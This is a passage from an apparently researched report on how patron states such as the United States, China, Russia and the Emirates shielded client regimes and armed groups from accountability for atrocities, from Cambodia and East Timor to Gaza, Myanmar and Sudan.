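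China supplied most of the Khmer Rouge regime's foreign aid, including weapons, technicians and military training. Chinese advisers worked at sites that used forced labour, so Beijing had good reason to know how the regime treated people. The political scientist Andrew Mertha argues in *Brothers in Arms* (2014) that this aid gave China surprisingly little influence over policy. That supports the patrons' defence, but his evidence also shows how much the regime depended on the aid. China kept supplying it because it wanted an ally against Vietnam, which was close to the Soviet Union. Washington had similar priorities. In November 1975 Kissinger called the Khmer Rouge "murderous thugs" but said "we won't let that stand in our way", and he asked Thailand's foreign minister to tell them that the United States wanted to be friends.

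Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove Pol Pot from the capital within two weeks. In September 1979 the UN General Assembly voted 71 to 35, with 34 abstentions, to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. The United States and the United Kingdom voted with China in favor. From 1982 the seat belonged to a coalition in which the Khmer Rouge had the strongest army and ran foreign affairs. China kept sending that army weapons through Thailand.

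Western governments said that giving Cambodia's UN seat to the government Vietnam had installed would reward an invasion. But some states had proposed leaving the seat empty, which would have rewarded neither Vietnam nor the Khmer Rouge. Fear of losing a client explains little about the Western votes, because the Khmer Rouge had never been a Western client. In the 1980s campaigners also asked governments to sue Cambodia at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention, but none did.

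### Guatemala, Ethiopia and Iraq

**Guatemala.** Between 1981 and 1983, the army destroyed hundreds of Mayan villages that it accused of helping left-wing guerrillas. A UN-backed truth commission found in 1999 that the state had committed acts of genocide. It estimated that more than 200,000 people died or disappeared in the 36-year civil war, and about four-fifths of the violations it recorded took place between 1981 and 1983. If the same share of the victims died or disappeared in those three years, they would number about 160,000, but the recorded cases are an uneven sample and other estimates are in the tens of thousands.

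The CIA reported in February 1982 that commanders in Guatemala's Ixil region had orders to destroy villages that cooperated with the guerrillas. That December President Reagan met the country's ruler, General Efraín Ríos Montt, and told reporters that the general was getting "a bum rap" on human rights. Two days later soldiers began killing more than 200 people in the village of Dos Erres. The next month Reagan lifted a ban on selling helicopter parts to the Guatemalan army.

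Washington had limited leverage. Guatemala had refused American military aid in 1977 rather than accept criticism of its human rights record, and Israel had become an important supplier of weapons and advice. Washington could still have declined to vouch for Ríos Montt, even if it couldn't stop him.

**Ethiopia.** A military committee called the Derg overthrew the emperor in 1974. Its leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, killed his left-wing rivals and many other young people in the Red Terror of 1976–78. Human Rights Watch estimated that 10,000 or more died in the capital alone, and a figure attributed to Amnesty International goes as high as 500,000. Hundreds of thousands more died in the famine of 1983–85, which the army made worse by attacking farmland and markets in rebel areas.

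Ethiopia is the case that best supports patrons' fear of losing a client. The United States had armed the country for decades. In February 1977 the Carter administration announced a cut in military aid on human rights grounds, and in April Mengistu expelled most of the American military mission. After Somalia invaded, the Soviet Union sent about $1 billion in arms and Cuba sent more than 10,000 troops. East Germany helped train the security service. The terror, which Mengistu conducted openly, got worse. But Mengistu had signed a first arms agreement with Moscow in December 1976, before Carter took office, so the aid cut probably hastened the switch rather than caused it.

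The Soviet Union took years to persuade Mengistu to found a proper communist party, but its support could affect whether he stayed in power. Mikhail Gorbachev reduced that support in the late 1980s, and rebels defeated Mengistu in May 1991.

**Iraq.** From February to September 1988, Saddam Hussein's forces attacked Kurdish areas in a campaign called Anfal, using poison gas, razing villages and shooting captured civilians in the desert. Human Rights Watch estimated that 50,000 to 100,000 people were killed, while Kurdish officials say 182,000.

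Iraq had several patrons. The Soviet Union and France sold it most of its major weapons. The United States guaranteed loans for food purchases and supplied intelligence for the war against Iran, even though it had known since 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons. When Iraq gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, American officials suggested that Iran was partly to blame. In May the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq.

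No single supplier could have controlled Saddam, and officials in Washington feared that Iran would win the war. That fear cannot explain why the administration still supported Iraq after Iran accepted a ceasefire in July. In September, Secretary of State George Shultz publicly condemned the gassing of Kurds, but the administration opposed a sanctions bill that the Senate had passed and kept guaranteeing Iraq's loans.

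### East Timor as a test of leverage

East Timor offers a rare comparison because the United States backed Indonesia's army there in 1975 and threatened to punish it over the territory in 1999. Portugal was preparing to give up the small colony when Indonesia decided to annex it. In March 1975, nine months before the invasion, Kissinger approved "a policy of silence" on the plan. *A Quarter Century of U.S. Support for Occupation* (Simpson 2005) quotes the ambassador's reasoning that the United States had "considerable interests in Indonesia and none in Timor".

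On 6 December 1975, President Suharto of Indonesia met President Ford and Kissinger in Jakarta and asked for their understanding if he took "rapid or drastic action" in East Timor. "We will understand and will not press you on the issue," Ford replied. Kissinger asked only that the action succeed quickly and preferably wait until he and Ford were home (Burr and Evans, *Ford, Kissinger and the Indonesian Invasion, 1975-76*, 2001). Indonesia launched its full invasion the next day. Within a week, White House staff found that virtually all the equipment Indonesian forces used was American, although the two countries had agreed that Indonesia could use such arms only in self-defence.

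Washington delayed new arms sales to Indonesia for six months, but it let existing deliveries continue and made four new offers during that time. Jimmy Carter's administration went further, approving the sale of sixteen A-4 jets in 1978 as Indonesia prepared to bomb the resistance. East Timor's truth commission (CAVR) estimated in its *Profile of Violations* that the conflict caused at least 102,800 deaths between 1974 and 1999, give or take 12,000. About 18,600 were killings, and the rest were from hunger and illness. History News Network's *East Timor truth commission finds U.S. culpable* gives the commission's upper estimate as 180,000, and some writers put the toll above 200,000. East Timor's population in 1975 was about 650,000.

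Washington had real leverage over Indonesia's invasion of East Timor and used almost none of it. Kissinger later said that the slaughter would have happened whatever he did, according to Jacobin's *Kissinger in East Timor* (2023), but the documents make that hard to believe. Suharto passed up a chance to invade in September 1975 partly because he worried about the Western reaction, and he apparently delayed the December attack for Ford's visit. Kissinger's own briefing papers credited American arms law with restraining Suharto. In April 1976 an Indonesian general told an American counterpart that his forces were short of "ammunition of all calibers", so refusing to supply it would have hurt them. Suharto could hardly have turned to Moscow or Beijing instead, since he had come to power by destroying the communists. None of this proves that he would have given up East Timor under American pressure.

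Suharto fell in May 1998, and in January 1999 his successor, B. J. Habibie, unexpectedly offered East Timor a choice between autonomy and independence. Indonesia insisted on keeping order during the vote, and its army then armed militias to terrorise supporters of independence. The Jakarta Post's *US stood by as Indonesia deployed militia in Timor Leste conflict* (2019) reported that American files released later show Washington knew about this but chose to preserve its military ties. In April 1999, Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, met Indonesia's military chief, General Wiranto. The Nation's *US Complicity in Timor* reported that Blair was supposed to demand an end to the militias but instead offered new training.

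On 30 August more than 78 per cent of voters chose independence. Soldiers and militias killed an estimated 1,500 people, drove more than 250,000 into Indonesian West Timor and destroyed most of the territory's infrastructure. The reversal then came quickly:

- **9 September:** President Clinton suspended military cooperation. In the White House's *Statement by the President on East Timor* (1999), he also made his support for future economic aid depend on how Indonesia handled the crisis. The same day Wiranto told Habibie that the army would not accept foreign troops, according to Jenkins (1999), in *A general squeeze and Habibie succumbs*, and Habibie turned down a visiting Security Council mission that wanted him to admit them.
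- **11 September:** Clinton also stopped arms sales worth about $100 million, as Holland (1999), in *Clinton suspends U.S. military sales to Indonesia*, reported.
- **12 September:** Habibie agreed to an international force.
- **20 September:** The first Australian-led troops landed.

Indonesia stood to lose much more than arms. The Christian Science Monitor's *What made Indonesia accept peacekeepers* lists $5.9 billion pledged for that year's budget and up to $8 billion in debt that the government wanted to reschedule. The timing makes it very likely that the threats mattered, but a lot had changed since 1975. The Cold War was over, and the financial crisis had helped bring Suharto down, as Simpson (2018) describes in *Twenty Years after Suharto's Downfall*. The crisis had also left Indonesia dependent on foreign lenders. Habibie had called the vote himself, UN staff had witnessed what followed,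 and Australia had troops ready to go. According to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Mission to Indonesia* (1999), confronting Indonesian officials with evidence that their accounts were false also helped change their policy.

The most important difference was probably that the government was split in 1999. An Indonesian economist told the Christian Science Monitor that most of his colleagues thought the sanctions threat was a bluff, and that Habibie used it against his generals. In 1975 no one in the government would have used an American threat against the army, because Suharto controlled both. So the events of 1999 show that pressure can make a divided government give way within days, but not that it would have stopped Suharto.

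Earlier pressure might have saved lives in 1999. Human Rights Watch found that the countries with leverage had been reluctant to use it for fear of setting back Indonesia's economic recovery and political stability. Habibie gave a similar reason for having refused foreign troops before the vote. In *To stop the dogs of war* (Jenkins, 2001), Habibie says that admitting them would have humiliated the army and endangered the country's stability, and Jenkins finds this persuasive. The argument is stronger against peacekeepers than against telling Wiranto in April that he would lose his American training and arms because of the militias.

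The break did not last long. Within two weeks of the suspension, the American ambassador told an Indonesian general that Washington did not want East Timor to damage relations further. *Standing Up to State and Congress* (Priest, 2000) reports that Blair visited Jakarta the following April to mend military ties, over the ambassador's objections.

### Who stood trial, and when

| Killings | When protection weakened | Convictions |
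|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 1965–66 | 1998, when Suharto fell | None for the army's campaign |
| East Pakistan | December 1971 | Bengali collaborators, from 1972; no Pakistani officer |
| Cambodia | 1991, when China stopped arming the Khmer Rouge | Three senior figures, from 2010 |
| East Timor | September 1999 | 84 people in East Timor, mostly militiamen; Indonesian courts overturned all six of their own convictions |
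| Guatemala | 1990, when the US suspended military aid | Soldiers and militiamen; Ríos Montt in 2013, annulled after ten days |
| Ethiopia | 1989–91 | Mengistu, in his absence, in 2006 |
| Iraq | August 1990, when it invaded Kuwait | Ali Hassan al-Majid, who ran Anfal, in 2007 |

Losing a foreign patron was rarely enough to bring a leader to trial. Leaders from Cambodia, Ethiopia and Iraq were tried after enemies had driven them from power. In Indonesia, Pakistan and Guatemala, the armed forces responsible kept much of their influence, and no national leader's conviction for these killings has lasted. Ethiopia convicted Mengistu of genocide under a national law that, unlike the Genocide Convention, protects political groups, but he had fled to Zimbabwe, which has never handed him over.

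Patrons sometimes kept shielding their clients after a defeat. Bangladesh wanted to try 195 Pakistani soldiers whom India held as prisoners. In August 1972 China vetoed Bangladesh's application to join the UN, and Pakistan was holding large numbers of Bengalis. Bangladesh dropped the trials in April 1974 and joined the UN that September. In 1999 UN experts proposed that the Security Council create a tribunal for the Khmer Rouge, but China opposed it. Cambodia and the UN later set up a joint court, but Pol Pot had died in 1998.

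In 2003 UN-backed prosecutors in East Timor charged Wiranto with crimes against humanity. He denied responsibility, and Indonesia refused to surrender him. He became a senior minister in 2016.

None of these courts tried an official of a patron government. The Iraqi tribunal, which the American-led occupation set up, could try only Iraqis and residents of Iraq. East Timor's truth commission found that American support was "fundamental" to the invasion and occupation, and it asked for reparations. After Guatemala's commission reported in 1999, Clinton said the United States had been wrong to support forces engaged in repression. In Indonesia, Suharto died in 2008 without facing trial for any of the killings. In November 2025 President Prabowo Subianto, his former son-in-law, declared him a national hero.

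## Protection of client governments and armed groups in recent wars

Historians waited decades for the files that showed what Ford had told Suharto. In the wars since 2011, UN investigators, satellite companies and people with phones have often documented atrocities within weeks, and have sometimes traced the weapons too, so governments that protect the perpetrators can seldom claim that they did not know. Some of these protectors are middle powers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have no Security Council veto but do have money and close ties to states with one.

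| Who gets protection | Main protectors | Means | What it has blocked | The protectors' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's government, until 2024 | Russia, Iran | Air power, troops, vetoes, asylum | An ICC referral; Assad's arrest | They were helping a lawful government fight terrorists |
| Israel | United States | Arms, vetoes, sanctions on the ICC | Council action; arrests | Israel is defending itself, and the ICC has no jurisdiction |
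| Myanmar's army | China, Russia | Arms, the expectation of a veto | Sanctions; an ICC referral | The conflict is an internal matter and the arms trade is legal |
| Rapid Support Forces in Sudan | United Arab Emirates, allegedly | Arms, money, diplomacy | Penalties for the supplier | The Emirates deny arming anyone |
| Saudi-led coalition in Yemen | United States, United Kingdom, France | Aircraft, bombs, refuelling | Pressure to stop the bombing | An ally was defending itself, and Western advice reduced mistakes |

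### Syria

In July 2015 Syrian president Bashar al-Assad publicly admitted that his army was short of men. Iran had sent officers and militias, including fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement it arms, but the rebels were still gaining ground. Russia began bombing the rebels on 30 September. With Russian air cover, the government retook eastern Aleppo in December 2016 and most other rebel strongholds by the end of 2018.

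Syria's government had asked for help against terrorists, as Moscow stressed, and some of the rebels were jihadists, but this has no bearing on how the Russian and Syrian air forces fought. In 2020 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian aircraft had carried out two indiscriminate attacks in Idlib province in 2019, one on a market and one on a compound that housed displaced people. Russia denied the finding.

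Russia initially supported investigating chemical attacks in Syria, voting in August 2015 to create the team that would name those responsible. The team blamed Islamic State for some attacks and the government for others, and Russia ended its work only after the finding on Khan Shaykhun. The chemical weapons agency's own investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several more attacks, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Russia's vetoes delayed the findings but did not prevent them. Its veto of the ICC referral helped Assad more, because it left no international court that could use the findings.

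On 27 November 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group, launched an offensive and reached Damascus eleven days later. Russia was tied down in Ukraine, and Israel had just badly weakened Hezbollah. Russian jets bombed the rebels, but Russia would not commit enough force to save an army that had mostly stopped fighting. Assad left through a Russian air base on 8 December, and Russia gave him asylum in Moscow.

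The defeat opened Syria to investigators. The UN body that collects evidence for future trials, which Assad had never let into the country, sent its head to Damascus within two weeks. A Syrian judge later issued a warrant for Assad. When Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, went to Moscow in October 2025, Syrian officials said he would ask Vladimir Putin to hand Assad over. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia had taken Assad in for humanitarian reasons. Syria can bargain with the bases Russia wants to keep there. But Russia's other clients are watching how it treats one who has lost power, which probably makes Assad more valuable to Moscow.

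### Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel in which gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. By the end of 2025 Israel's response had killed more than 70,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians. Researchers at Brown University estimated that the United States gave Israel at least $21.7 billion in military aid during the first two years of the war.

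In May 2024 the State Department told Congress it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in some attacks that broke the law of war. The department also accepted Israel's assurances of lawful use, so deliveries continued. That month President Biden held back one shipment of 3,500 bombs to discourage an assault on the city of Rafah. He released the smaller bombs in July, and Donald Trump released the rest in January 2025.

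On 21 November 2024, the ICC issued warrants for leaders on both sides. Judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant had used starvation as a method of warfare and were responsible for murder and persecution. They also issued a warrant for Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military commander, on charges that included extermination, rape and hostage-taking. Israel had already announced that it had killed Deif in July. Hamas confirmed his death in January 2025, and the court closed his case. The prosecutor had also sought warrants for two other Hamas leaders, but Israel killed both before the judges ruled.

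Hamas also had foreign support, mainly money and weapons from Iran, but Iran could not keep Hamas's leaders alive. Netanyahu, by contrast, has repeatedly visited Washington. Hungary received him in April 2025 while it was still an ICC member. France, another member, said he had immunity because Israel had never joined the court, although the ICC's appeals judges had rejected that argument in the case of Omar al-Bashir.

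Biden called the ICC's warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant "outrageous", and Trump later imposed sanctions on the court. Israel and the United States both object that the court has no jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states, but the court relies on the membership of Palestine, which joined in 2015. Israel's better argument is that it has independent courts, which should have the first chance to deal with any crimes. This would block the ICC only if Israel were investigating the conduct in the warrants, and there is no public sign that it has opened a criminal case against either man.

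In December 2023, South Africa accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice. Israel says that it is fighting Hamas, which hides among civilians, and that the charge is a libel. The Biden administration called the case "meritless". The judges have not yet decided whether Israel committed genocide, but in January 2024 they ordered it to prevent genocidal acts and to let in aid. That May they ordered it to halt its offensive in Rafah. Israel read the order as forbidding only operations that could destroy the Palestinians as a group, and continued the offensive.

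The United States can veto any attempt by the Security Council to enforce these orders. It has also put pressure on South Africa. In February 2025 Trump stopped aid to the country, partly over the lawsuit, also citing a land law that he said discriminated against white farmers. South Africa continued the case, and Jeles (2026) reported in *South Africa submits filing to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with its rulings* that it had sent the court a comprehensive dossier in late August 2026. Amnesty International's *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to Press Israel* (2026) called on other governments to make Israel obey. Frykberg (2026) reports in *Gaza genocide* that analysts accuse South Africa's government of hypocrisy because the country still sells coal to Israel.

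A judgment in South Africa's genocide case against Israel is years away. South Africa has until November 2027 to answer Israel's arguments, and Israel's next submission is due in May 2029, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026).

### Myanmar

Tom Andrews, a UN human rights expert, found that Myanmar's army received at least $1 billion in weapons and related supplies in the two years after it seized power in February 2021. About $406 million came from Russia and $267 million from China. Both governments accused him of exceeding his mandate and maligning a legal trade. Companies in Singapore supplied another $254 million. Singapore's government investigated them, and their shipments fell by about 90 per cent the following year.

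China has protected Myanmar's army when doing so served Chinese interests. In October 2023 it apparently tolerated a rebel offensive near its border, where gangs protected by pro-army militias were defrauding Chinese citizens. When the army began to lose the north, China closed border crossings and pressured the rebels, who gave back the city of Lashio in April 2025.

The Gambia, a West African country with fewer than three million people, found a way around this protection. In November 2019 it sued Myanmar at the ICJ over its treatment of the Rohingya, acting on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, according to UN investigators in IIMM's *ICJ*. The Gambia did not need the Security Council's approval because both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, which lets its parties bring such disputes to the court.

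On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. It was the first time the court had found a state responsible for committing genocide. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026), David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, lists the genocidal acts as killing Rohingya, seriously harming them and imposing measures to prevent births. The army and other security forces killed at least 10,000 people and wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages, according to findings collected in *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. The court rejected a separate claim that Myanmar had publicly incited genocide.

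Myanmar maintains that it was fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The judges accepted that those attacks had happened but disagreed about the army's purpose. Under the court's earlier rulings, judges may infer an intent to destroy a group from a pattern of conduct only if no other explanation is reasonable. The six dissenters had no doubt that the army had committed serious abuses, but they thought it might have wanted to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively. The UN's human rights chief took a similar view at the time, calling the operation a "textbook example of ethnic cleansing" (UN News, 2026).

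The international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the ICJ majority kept the old test but applied it to the evidence more flexibly. In its earlier cases about Bosnia and Croatia, the court could rely on judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal. No international court had tried Myanmar's commanders, so the judges relied mainly on material from UN investigators, including 40 detailed witness statements. If the ICJ had required criminal verdicts first, a patron that kept its client out of the ICC would in effect have shielded it at the ICJ too.

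The judges did not consistently vote in line with their governments' policies either. The French judge and two German judges, one of whom Myanmar had appointed for the case, dissented along with the Chinese judge, although France and Germany had both intervened in the proceedings in defence of the convention. The American judge voted with the majority.

The court ordered Myanmar to prosecute suspects, compensate the Rohingya and let them return safely, and gave it two years to report on restitution and compensation. Myanmar called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). The UN received reports that 114 air strikes across Myanmar killed 80 people between 20 and 28 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council Live* (2026).

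If Myanmar does not comply with the ruling, The Gambia can turn to the Security Council under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter. Velez (2026) recommends this in *Myanmar*, on behalf of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group. Daniel Forti of Crisis Group doubts that it would work, and told Lederer (2026), in *Rights groups urge sanctions after top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide*, that the ruling "will not alter China's calculations". At a Security Council meeting on 7 December, Britain and France pressed for a discussion of the judgment while China and Russia defended Myanmar's government, Radio Free Asia (2026) reported. The UN's Human Rights Council, where no country has a veto, did call on Myanmar to comply (ABC News, *UN Human Rights Council adopts call for Myanmar to comply*, 2026).

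The judgment also does not hold individuals responsible. Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017, is now Myanmar's president, and ICC judges have announced no decision on the warrant that the prosecutor requested two years ago. Lederer expects that the United States would veto any referral of the rest of Myanmar's crimes, because it is trying to cripple the ICC. That campaign is unrelated to Myanmar but benefits its generals, even though the United States declared in 2022 that the army had committed genocide against the Rohingya.

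The Myanmar ruling may help South Africa's case against Israel. Anadolu's *Myanmar genocide ruling offers 'blueprint' for South Africa's case against Israel* (2026) quotes lawyers who point out that the judges explained how genocidal intent can exist alongside a military aim. But a nine-to-six majority is fragile, and the bench will have changed by the time the Gaza case ends.

### Sudan

War broke out in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The United Arab Emirates was accused of flying weapons for the RSF to Amdjarass, in eastern Chad, several times a week, and in January 2024 a panel of UN experts called the accusation credible. In 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan. It concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly supplied them, since no other country was known to have bought that type of howitzer from China.

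The Emirates deny arming either side and say the flights carried aid and supplies for a field hospital. They also point out that the UN panel's 2025 report made no finding against them. Flight records alone can't settle the question, because they don't show what a plane carried. The weapons are stronger evidence, because investigators can compare their factory markings with sales records. The weapons and the panel's findings together make the denial hard to believe, though no court has examined the evidence.

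The RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, on 26 October 2025. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, and a UN fact-finding mission saw "hallmarks of genocide" in the attack. The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, acknowledged abuses and promised to investigate. His suppliers had ample warning, because a UN panel had estimated that RSF fighters and allied militias killed between 10,000 and 15,000 people in El Geneina, another Darfur city, in 2023. The army also has foreign suppliers, including Egypt and Iran, and its aircraft have repeatedly bombed markets.

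The Security Council has banned arms deliveries to Darfur since 2004. In September 2025 it renewed the sanctions without naming the United Arab Emirates, an alleged supplier. A state without a veto can avoid being named if other governments have something to lose by criticising it. Britain leads the drafting of Council texts on Sudan, and the Emirates reportedly cancelled meetings with British ministers in 2024 because Britain had not defended them at the Council. The Emirates host American forces, and in March 2025 they promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That September they also acted as mediators, joining the United States, Egypt and Saudi Arabia in calling for an end to outside military support in Sudan.

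The accusations have not isolated the Emirates at the UN. In a Security Council straw poll on the next secretary-general at the end of November 2026, only one permanent member voted against the Emirati candidate, according to Banjo (2026), in *Only 1 Permanent Member Voted Against UAE's Candidate*. Governments weigh many things in such votes, so this is only weak evidence that the accusations over Sudan have done the Emirates little diplomatic harm.

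### Taking a patron to court

Under international law, a patron state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide by an armed group it supports. Serbia had paid and armed the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the Srebrenica massacre. In 2007 the ICJ did not hold Serbia responsible for the genocide itself, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed it. But the court found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide, since it had influence over the killers and did not use it to try to stop them. By the court's reasoning, this duty is heaviest for the states with the most influence, which are usually the patrons. The court awarded Bosnia no compensation, however, because Bosnia could not show that Serbian pressure would have stopped the massacre.

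Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates under the Genocide Convention at the International Court of Justice in March 2025. Two months later, the court voted nine to seven to remove the case from its list because the Emirates had joined the convention with a reservation that excludes such disputes from the court's jurisdiction. The judges therefore did not consider the evidence about weapons.

Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice in March 2024 for "facilitating genocide" in Gaza. Germany was Israel's second-largest source of imported arms, after the United States. The judges declined to order Germany to stop its arms exports but let the case continue. In September 2026 Germany asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

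A person who sent weapons to the RSF could in theory face the ICC, because the Darfur referral is not limited to Sudanese suspects. But the Rome Statute requires proof that someone who aids a crime does so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The judges who convicted Charles Taylor needed to find only that he knew how his help would be used. An official who armed the RSF to win a war or secure a gold supply, while knowing that it massacred civilians, might therefore escape conviction at the ICC.

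### Yemen

In March 2015 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Arab states began bombing Yemen to restore a government that the Houthis, a northern movement supported by Iran, had driven from the capital. The United States, Britain and France supplied aircraft and bombs, and American tankers refuelled the coalition's jets until November 2018. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, attributes nearly 9,000 civilian deaths to the air strikes. The UN's development agency estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, most of them from indirect causes such as hunger and disease. The Houthis also shelled cities, laid mines and tortured prisoners.

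The coalition answered that Yemen's recognised government had invited it and that its own investigators looked into alleged mistakes. The investigators mostly found that the pilots had acted lawfully. Western officials argued that their training and guided bombs made the strikes more accurate, but a guided bomb doesn't help if the crew has chosen the wrong target. In August 2018 an American-made guided bomb hit a school bus in Dahyan and killed 40 children.

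The Human Rights Council appointed a group of experts in 2017 to investigate the war in Yemen. They found likely war crimes on all sides, warned the countries supplying arms that they might be complicit, and in 2020 recommended that the Security Council refer Yemen to the ICC. In October 2021 the Human Rights Council voted 21 to 18, with seven abstentions, against extending their mandate, which ended the inquiry. It was the first resolution the council had voted down since its creation in 2006.

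Saudi Arabia was not a member of the council, but the Guardian later reported, citing officials and diplomats, that the kingdom had lobbied against the inquiry with threats and incentives. It allegedly warned Indonesia, which has more Muslims than any other country, that Indonesians might find it harder to travel to Mecca. Indonesia, Bangladesh, Senegal and Togo had abstained the year before but now voted against the inquiry, as did China and Russia. Saudi Arabia was therefore able to defeat the inquiry even though Britain and France, which were still selling the coalition weapons, voted to keep it.

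Monitors recorded 823 civilian casualties in the four months before the inquiry ended and 1,535 in the four months after. Fighting was intensifying anyway, so the end of the inquiry may not explain the rise.

### Clients with clients of their own

The RSF became an Emirati partner in Yemen. Sudan sent thousands of men to fight for the coalition, many of them from the RSF, and the Gulf states paid. The Emirates also supplied weapons to groups inside Yemen, including the Southern Transitional Council, which wanted an independent south. The Emirates rely on American arms and protection, which indirectly connects the United States to RSF commanders in Darfur whom it accuses of genocide.

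A great power can shield an armed group through such a chain without wanting it to win. The United States protects the Emirates because of its bases, investment and a shared enemy in Iran. The Emirates can then supply a group that Washington would not arm by buying weapons elsewhere, such as Chinese howitzers, which American resale conditions do not cover. When evidence of the transfers comes out, the great power has to decide whether to quarrel with a useful ally over a distant war. In January 2025 the United States declared that the RSF had committed genocide and imposed sanctions on Dagalo and seven companies based in the Emirates, but not on the Emirati government.

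A patron's clients may also fight each other. In December 2025 the southern separatists seized territory near Yemen's border with Saudi Arabia. The Saudis bombed what they described as an Emirati arms shipment at the port of Mukalla. The Emirates denied that it contained weapons but withdrew their remaining troops from Yemen. Saudi-backed forces routed the separatists within days, and the Saudi-led coalition said that the separatists' leader, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, had fled to Abu Dhabi.

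### What has loosened protection

Defeat has had the most dramatic effect. It removed Assad's government and opened its prisons and archives in less than two weeks, after 13 years of UN reports had failed to do either. But a defeated leader can still avoid trial if his patron grants him asylum.

A change of government in the patron state has had weaker and less lasting effects. In February 2021 Biden ended American support for "offensive operations" in Yemen, but the Saudis went on bombing for another 14 months, partly because American contractors still maintained their aircraft. In 2024 Biden resumed selling offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia. On Gaza, Trump removed the one restriction that Biden had imposed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes reports that the Trump administration has moved towards engaging with Myanmar's rulers.

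Protectors and clients have changed policy faster when the war began to harm them. A missile and drone attack briefly halved Saudi oil output in September 2019, and in January 2022 the Houthis struck Abu Dhabi. A truce that April largely ended the air campaign. In Gaza, the change came after Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in September 2025 in Qatar, which hosts a large American base. Within three weeks Trump had Netanyahu telephone Qatar's prime minister from the White House to apologise, and announced a peace plan. A ceasefire began on 10 October. Hamas was also exhausted and under pressure from Arab governments, so American leverage was not the only cause. Israel continued its deadly strikes, and the ceasefire did nothing to bring anyone to trial.

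Findings by courts and inquiries have not by themselves made a main protector abandon its client in any of these five wars, but they have had some influence on governments with less at stake. Singapore acted on Andrews's report. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel after its own legal review, though it largely exempted parts for F-35 jets. Findings also outlast many governments. European prosecutors had already used UN evidence against Syrian officials before Assad fell. Myanmar's Rohingya survivors now have a binding judgment, but it will be enforced only if a government in Myanmar carries it out or China lets others enforce it.

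## International proceedings against permanent members

A permanent member can shield its own forces from the Security Council just as it can shield a client. International courts and UN bodies have still examined the conduct of all five permanent members. No international court has held an official or soldier from any of them in custody for atrocity crimes.

| Conduct | Scale | Inquiry | Finding | Public warrants | Judgment |
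|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in Chechnya, from 1999 | Tens of thousands of civilians killed | European Court of Human Rights | Unlawful killings and disappearances | None | More than 250 against the state |
| Russia in Ukraine | About 15,000 verified civilian deaths from 2022 to 2025 | ICC, UN commission, European Court | Crimes against humanity | Six | Against the state, in 2025 |
| China in Xinjiang, from 2017 | Possibly a million or more people detained | UN human rights office | Possible crimes against humanity | None | None |
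| United States in Afghanistan and secret prisons | At least 78 prisoners allegedly abused | ICC | Reasonable basis to suspect torture | None | Only against European states that helped |
| United Kingdom in Iraq, 2003 | At least seven prisoners allegedly killed, dozens abused | ICC | Reasonable basis to suspect war crimes | None | Against the state in 2011, over other killings |
| France in Rwanda, to 1994 | At least half a million killed, by Rwandans | African panel | Failure to use its influence | None | None |
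| France in Algeria, 1954–62 | Hundreds of thousands killed | Red Cross visits | Torture of prisoners | None | None |

How far a case went has had little to do with the number of victims. The ICC's prosecutor made detailed findings about a small group of British soldiers because Britain had joined the court, but no court has jurisdiction over what China does in Xinjiang. Russia is the only one of the five permanent members whose officials face warrants. It fought on the territory of a state that had accepted the ICC's jurisdiction, and two of the other members wanted the case to go ahead.

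### Russia pays for Chechnya

Russia joined the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, in 1996 and accepted the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg in 1998. The court hears complaints against governments, including those from individuals. It can award compensation but cannot try people for crimes.

The European Court of Human Rights issued its first judgments on Chechnya in February 2005. One concerned Katyr-Yurt, a village that Russian aircraft had bombed five years earlier after rebels entered it. The bombing killed Zara Isayeva's son and three nieces as they tried to leave. Russia had not declared a state of emergency, so the judges applied ordinary peacetime law. They accepted that the army had to act against the rebels, but found that it had not planned the operation with enough care for the villagers' lives.

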